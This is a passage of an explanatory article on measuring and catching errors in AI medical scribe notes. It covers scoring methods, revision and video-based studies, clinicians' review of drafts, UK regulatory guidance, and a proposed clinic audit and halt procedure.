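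One person's score for one note means very little, but averaging scores from many raters makes them more reliable. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.07, the average of 30 people's ratings would correlate at about 0.69 with the average of another 30, provided everyone scores the same notes. In the comparison of 11 AI tools with 18 clinicians, 30 raters scored notes out of 50 on a modified PDQI-9. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* reports that, for the back pain case, the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 and the AI notes 20.3. A gap that large is hard to attribute to a few strict raters.

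### Choosing a measure for each job

A hospital might use a measure to choose which notes to check more closely, to compare scribes on the same recordings, or to flag a particular fault before the doctor signs. The evidence supports different measures for each use.

| Measure | Screen notes | Compare scribes | Raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE or BERTScore | No | Rough check only, with recall and precision shown separately | No |
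| Concept F1 | No | Coverage of topics only | No |
| Negation F1 | No | Only alongside a count of omitted denials | No |
| Claims matched against a checked reference | No | Yes | No |
| Check for blank required slots | Yes, for those slots | Yes, for those slots | Yes |
| Fact-by-fact check against the transcript | Yes, after a local test | Yes, after a local test | Yes, if it names the missing fact |
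| Model judge's single overall mark | Only after a local test | Only after a local test | No |
| PDQI-9, one rater | No | No | No |
| PDQI-9, many raters and notes | No | General quality only | No |

The first four measures need a reference note, which a new consultation doesn't have, so they can't be used to screen notes or raise alarms. When comparing scribes, a hospital should also have clinicians count critical omissions and reversed findings, since none of the correlations shows that a higher score means fewer of these errors.

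A local test needs enough serious errors to be informative. If a hospital deliberately leaves 30 allergies out of its own notes to test a check, and the check catches every omission, it could still miss almost 10% of such omissions in use (the upper 95% confidence limit). If it catches all of 100 such omissions, that limit falls to about 3%.

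## Correcting the draft and signing it

A check that detects a missing allergy protects the patient only once the allergy is added to the note. Software can try to add it before the clinician opens the draft.

### Adding what the draft left out

Hossain and colleagues call their method Coverage-Directed Revision. It works on a finished draft, so a hospital could add it to a scribe that it already uses:

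1. A language model reads the numbered turns of the transcript and builds a graph of the medical concepts, with the turns that mention each one. The graph also contains relationships between concepts, but the method ignores them.
2. The model lists the concepts in the draft, and the software picks out the transcript concepts that have no close match there.
3. For each missing concept, the software writes a checklist item with the concept's name and the first two turns that mention it, quoted word for word.
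4. The model receives the draft and the checklist. If the quoted turns support an item, the model must add a short sentence about it under the right heading and leave unrelated text alone.

The last instruction is compulsory because a softer one tends to produce a note almost identical to the draft.

In the invented consultation, the software should find the penicillin allergy and the possible fever in the transcript but not in the draft, and the model would add both. It would not correct the other two faults, because the draft already mentions arm pain and ramipril.

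| Score | Original draft | After the additions |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for facts | 57% | 75% |
| Concept F1 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Negation F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The revised draft has a perfect concept score, yet it still reports a symptom the patient denied and a drug the patient no longer takes.

The added sentences can also be wrong. Suppose a patient mentions a drug twice and says only later that they stopped taking it. The checklist quotes the first two mentions, so the model could add the drug as a current medicine.

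Hossain and colleagues tested the method on their 45 rehabilitation sessions and on 40 ACI-Bench consultations. Recall rose with every model and prompt they tried, by up to 5.59 percentage points for concepts and 7.08 for claims. The table shows some of the results.

| Consultations and model | Concept recall, before and after | Claim recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rehabilitation, Qwen2.5-72B | 37.6% → 43.0% | 27.1% → 34.2% |
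| Rehabilitation, GPT-5 Pro | 48.6% → 51.3% | 43.4% → 46.6% |
| ACI-Bench, Qwen2.5-72B | 58.4% → 62.0% | 76.8% → 81.9% |
| ACI-Bench, Qwen3-235B | 60.4% → 65.5% | 82.9% → 84.9% |

When the researchers gave the model the full transcript instead of the checklist, with the same instruction to add what was missing, it recovered fewer of the therapists' concepts. Rechecking the draft therefore doesn't explain all of the gain from the checklist.

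But the gain is small in absolute terms. A therapist's note averaged 19.1 claims, so even a gain of 7.08 points means only about 1.4 more of the therapist's claims per note. Along with this gain, the three Qwen models added 4,703 claims to the rehabilitation notes, or about 35 per note. Some may be earlier claims reworded, but a clinician would still have to read much more text to gain one or two statements the therapist had thought worth recording.

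A model judge found support in the transcript for 75% of the added claims. It found none for the rest, about nine claims per note. The researchers can't tell how many of these are inventions and how many are true statements that the judge missed in a long transcript.

Precision fell in every test. On the rehabilitation sessions, average claim precision across four models dropped from 26.3% to 22.0% and F1 from 26.8% to 25.4%. Hossain and colleagues attribute this mainly to the therapists' very short notes, but the longer drafts still take more time to check. A safer design might show the clinician the checklist and let them choose what to add.

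### A scribe with a camera

Revising a draft against the transcript cannot add information that nobody said aloud. In the rehabilitation sessions, the method raised recall by 4.6 to 9.7 points for claims that the transcript supported, but by only 0.8 to 2.1 points for claims that it did not, such as how much help a patient needed to stand.

Video could supply some of this. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) had ten pharmacists use camera-equipped glasses to record simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The medicine packs were on hand in every interview. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in the patient's name, date of birth and allergies, and five fields for each drug. The researchers refined their instructions to the model on ten recordings and tested them on 100 others, first with the video and then with the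 sound alone.

| Result | Video and sound | Sound alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of 2,160 data points | 2,114 (98%) | 1,750 (81%) |
| Omissions | 10 | 358 |
| Commission errors | 36 | 52 |
| Drug name correct | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form correct | 97% | 28% |
| Reason for the drug correct | 99% | 99% |

Of the 410 errors made using audio alone, 267 concerned a drug's strength or form. Both are printed on the pack, so the speakers often had no need to say them. The reason for taking a drug came up in conversation, and adding video made no difference to errors about it.

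The comparison favours video. Menz and colleagues refined the instructions for video only, and they acknowledge that more work on the instructions might have improved the audio results. The lighting was also good and the medicine labels were new, whereas real patients often arrive without their medicines. The researchers didn't test gestures, so it is unknown whether video would capture a "no" that a patient gives by shaking their head.

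Most of the errors that remained with video were commission errors. There were 36 of these with video and 52 with audio, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the video errors changed an allergy to prawns to no known allergies. Another replaced dutasteride, a prostate drug, with solifenacin, a bladder drug. A camera can therefore nearly eliminate one kind of omission and still leave errors for a clinician to catch.

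The system also gave the pharmacist a transcript and pictures of the labels. The researchers could resolve all ten omissions using these, which suggests that reviewers do better with the evidence beside the note.

### Why a reviewer can miss an omission

The doctor can see the false "arm pain" in the draft, but has to remember the missing penicillin allergy unprompted. Hossain and colleagues point out that this brings back part of the work the scribe was meant to remove.

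Memory fades during a busy clinic. In Taylor's pilot, physicians started a quarter of the quality surveys at least 21 hours after the visit. This gives only a rough idea of how long a note may wait to be signed.

In an interview in Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026), Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, doubts that a doctor who has just seen 49 perfect notes will read the fiftieth with full attention. In Taylor's pilot, only about one draft in 51 had an omission that posed a serious risk, so a doctor could easily read 49 drafts without seeing one.

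Wachter also says that typing a note used to remind him of questions he hadn't asked. A doctor who only reads a draft may miss that reminder. Wachter's hospital has no technical way to confirm that a physician has read a note before signing it.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and gave the drafts to primary care doctors to review. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty messages, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The gap between these figures implies that doctors edited some drafts without correcting the error. 75% of the doctors considered the drafts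 safe.

Fox and colleagues add that the doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. They conclude that the special weakness on omissions is probably specific to model judges. But a doctor answering a message can reread the patient's question while checking the reply, whereas the conversation behind a clinical note is over. The test is therefore good evidence that reviewers miss many errors of both kinds, but weak evidence that omissions in scribes' notes are no harder to notice than false statements.

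### What clinicians change before signing

Edits are easier to count than errors because the software can log every change. In Taylor's pilot, the scribe's supplier compared drafts with final notes for 960 visits. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The amount a physician edits a draft doesn't prove how carefully they reviewed it, because many drafts need no changes and heavy edits may affect only the style. The percentage of text changed is also a weak indicator of safety. Adding "Allergic to penicillin" to a 300-word note changes 1% of it, while rewriting a harmless paragraph might change 20%.

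Surveys suggest that habits vary just as much among British GPs. *Ambient AI in primary care* covers 141 GPs who were using AI scribes. 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. 41% said they corrected nearly all of it, and 16% said they corrected 10% or less. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. GPs reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room (38%) and when the patient had a complex history (35%), so these notes are worth reading more slowly.

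Counting additions and deletions separately is more informative. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* describes 248 notes in which the scribe wrote 44,589 words. Clinicians added 18,140 words and deleted 2,274. The median note gained 50 words and lost none. The clinicians seem to have found far more missing from the drafts than wrong in them. But some additions were probably examination findings or reasoning that nobody had said aloud, so not all of them were omissions by the scribe.

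Clinicians edit the assessment and plan most, according to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. Those whose notes involve complex reasoning or face close legal and billing scrutiny reported putting more effort into restoring missing details and correcting errors. Some therefore used the scribe only for the sections they trusted. This may be sensible, but allergies and denied symptoms usually appear in the history, which a clinician focused on the plan may skim.

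None of these figures show what share of the dangerous errors clinicians remove. To measure that, researchers would have to find the errors in the draft by comparing it with the recording, then look for them in the signed note. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* notes that little research has compared real drafts with final notes.

### Errors that patients find afterwards

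Some errors remain in the signed summary and reach the patient. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (July 2026) draws on 44 stories from the public and a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults. One patient, who was also a healthcare professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The service eventually corrected it but described it as a typo. Another patient, who has a communication disability, read AI-generated notes that didn't match what they had meant to say.

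Stanciuc reported further cases on 31 August. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves. The scribe dropped "null", so the patient was told they had this damage, which can be a sign of multiple sclerosis. Another summary omitted a consultant's instruction to ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medicine. A third recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

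These cases include a negation error, an omission and an invention that clinicians missed. They don't show how often this happens, because people with a bad experience are more likely to send in a story. One patient told Healthwatch that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones, and Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make records better or worse.

Patients also can't look for a scribe's errors if they don't know that the clinic uses one. In the poll, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people with a recent appointment were unaware of any AI scribe, although many of their clinicians may not have used one. 69% said they would feel more comfortable if the clinician clearly committed to checking the output. Healthwatch wants regulators to set consistent standards for this, including how clinicians should check it.

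### What regulators and health services require

The main UK guidance sets no maximum rate for omissions or negation errors and no standard test for either. It relies on clinicians to review each note and on local organisations to monitor the product.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The guidance gives examples:

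| Product | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary for review | No |
| Turns the conversation into structured lists and prompts the clinician about missing data | No |
| Only summarises, but the maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis" | Yes |
| Suggests diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Saves transcripts without review and orders tests by itself | Yes |

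Most AI scribes of the kind described so far therefore fall outside device regulation, even if they often leave out allergies. The MHRA expects makers to reduce known hazards, such as invented content, through the product's design before relying on warnings. But its guidance doesn't cover the safe use of products that aren't devices.

The third row matters to anyone adding an omission check. A tool that finds a penicillin allergy in the conversation and asks the doctor whether to include it appears to fit that example. The case is less clear for a tool that points out that the doctor never asked about allergies. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells suppliers to guard against users instructing a scribe to "identify missing consultation components", especially if the scribe isn't registered as a device. A supplier of such a tool should ask the MHRA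 before selling it.

NHS England's guidance sets out most of the practical duties for hospitals and GP practices in England. Users must review and approve the output before anyone acts on it. Each organisation needs a clinical safety officer, a safety case (a documented argument that the product is safe enough to use) and a log of hazards, which may include missing critical information. The organisation should ask the supplier for evidence on error and omission rates, audit its own notes for as long as it uses the product, and collect its monitoring data independently of the supplier.

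NHS England's guidance leaves each organisation to define its own measures of accuracy, so two hospitals could follow it and accept very different error rates. NHS England also keeps a register of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

NHS England's digital chief and the head of the MHRA repeat in a letter to hospital leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), that users are responsible for validating what a scribe produces. They also tell boards to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Contracts should let the organisation check performance when the supplier updates the AI model.

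Doctors' organisations have objected to this division of responsibility. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) is concerned that responsibility falls on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. It also warns that regulators could treat similar products differently because their makers market them differently. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* describes dismay that doctors must judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. Biro and colleagues' results support the concern about relying on doctors' review, but they don't show that device regulation would make notes more accurate.

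The rules may still change. According to MedDeviceGuide, a website about device regulation, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body is investigating hospital scribes and should report in summer 2027.

Some US states have made their own rules. According to Medical Economics, a Texas law in force since September 2025 allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes only if they review all the records it generates and tell patients they are using it. Some lawyers think the law covers any note written with AI. Like the English guidance, it relies on the clinician's review.

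Official approval doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In Canada, Ontario's auditor general examined tests of scribes that the provincial government had recommended. The scribes regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information from simulated consultations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

### A procedure for a clinic

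Since no official test exists, a clinic has to write its own procedure. The procedure below focuses on the facts most likely to cause harm if they are missing or reversed.

| Step | What to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening the draft | Recall the patient's allergies, any drug changes, the denials that affected the decision, and the plan | Listing facts first helps model judges; untested in clinicians |
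| Allergies | Look under the allergy heading for a named allergy or a denial that the patient really gave | Audits find many errors here; no trial shows how many this check catches |
| Medicines | Check each drug's name and dose, and whether the patient still takes it | As for allergies |
| Pertinent negatives | Find each denial you recalled, and delete any that the patient didn't give | Audits and patients' reports confirm these errors; the check is untested |
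| Plan | Check every test, referral, prescription and warning, and whether it is done or only planned | Audits confirm these errors; the check is untested |
| Monthly audit | Compare a random sample of drafts and signed notes with the recordings | Recordings reveal errors that clinicians overlook; the best sample size is unknown |
| Halt | Stop using the scribe if a trigger below occurs | No published threshold |

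These checks would catch three of the four faults in the invented draft. They could miss the possible fever, because it is neither a denial nor part of the plan.

Clinicians should review the note as soon as possible, ideally before the next patient. They can also summarise aloud while the patient is still there: "So, no arm pain, no cough, you're allergic to penicillin, and you stopped ramipril two weeks ago." The patient can correct any mistake, and the transcript then contains each denial in the same sentence as the symptom. This takes a few seconds and seems sensible, but it needs testing.

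The audit reviewer should list the important facts from the recording before reading either version of the note. The clinic will need to keep the recordings and unedited drafts long enough for the audit, so it should arrange this with the supplier beforehand and explain it to patients.

Comparing the drafts with the signed notes measures the clinicians' review as well as the scribe. If the auditor finds ten serious errors in the drafts and six remain in the signed notes, the clinicians caught 40%. A clinic with that result shouldn't rely on review alone, even if its scribe has a low error rate.

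A small sample can easily miss a serious problem. Suppose 2% of notes have a serious omission:

| Notes audited | Chance of finding at least one such note | Listening time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 5 hours |
| 100 | 87% | 17 hours |
| 150 | 95% | 25 hours |

Many clinics can realistically audit 30 notes a month, but a clean record means little until several months of results have accumulated. The clinic can also sample riskier consultations, such as those with an interpreter, several speakers or a long drug list. It should report these results separately so that they don't distort the overall error rate.

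Four events should trigger a halt:

- **An error contributes to harm or a near miss.** Stop using the scribe for that kind of consultation, report the incident and check recent notes for the same fault.
- **Two of 30 randomly chosen signed notes contain a critical omission or reversal.** If the true rate were 1%, this would happen by chance in fewer than 4% of such samples.
- **The supplier changes the model or the template.** Pause until the new version has processed a set of saved test recordings and a clinician has checked the notes.
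- **Clinicians can't review the notes properly.** If drafts are piling up unread or people are signing them without opening them, the main safeguard has gone.

The 1% limit in the second trigger is a choice, and a clinic that prescribes many high-risk drugs may want a stricter one. Before restarting the scribe, the clinic should run the recordings that exposed the fault through it several times, because a language model can produce a correct note once and repeat the error on the next attempt.
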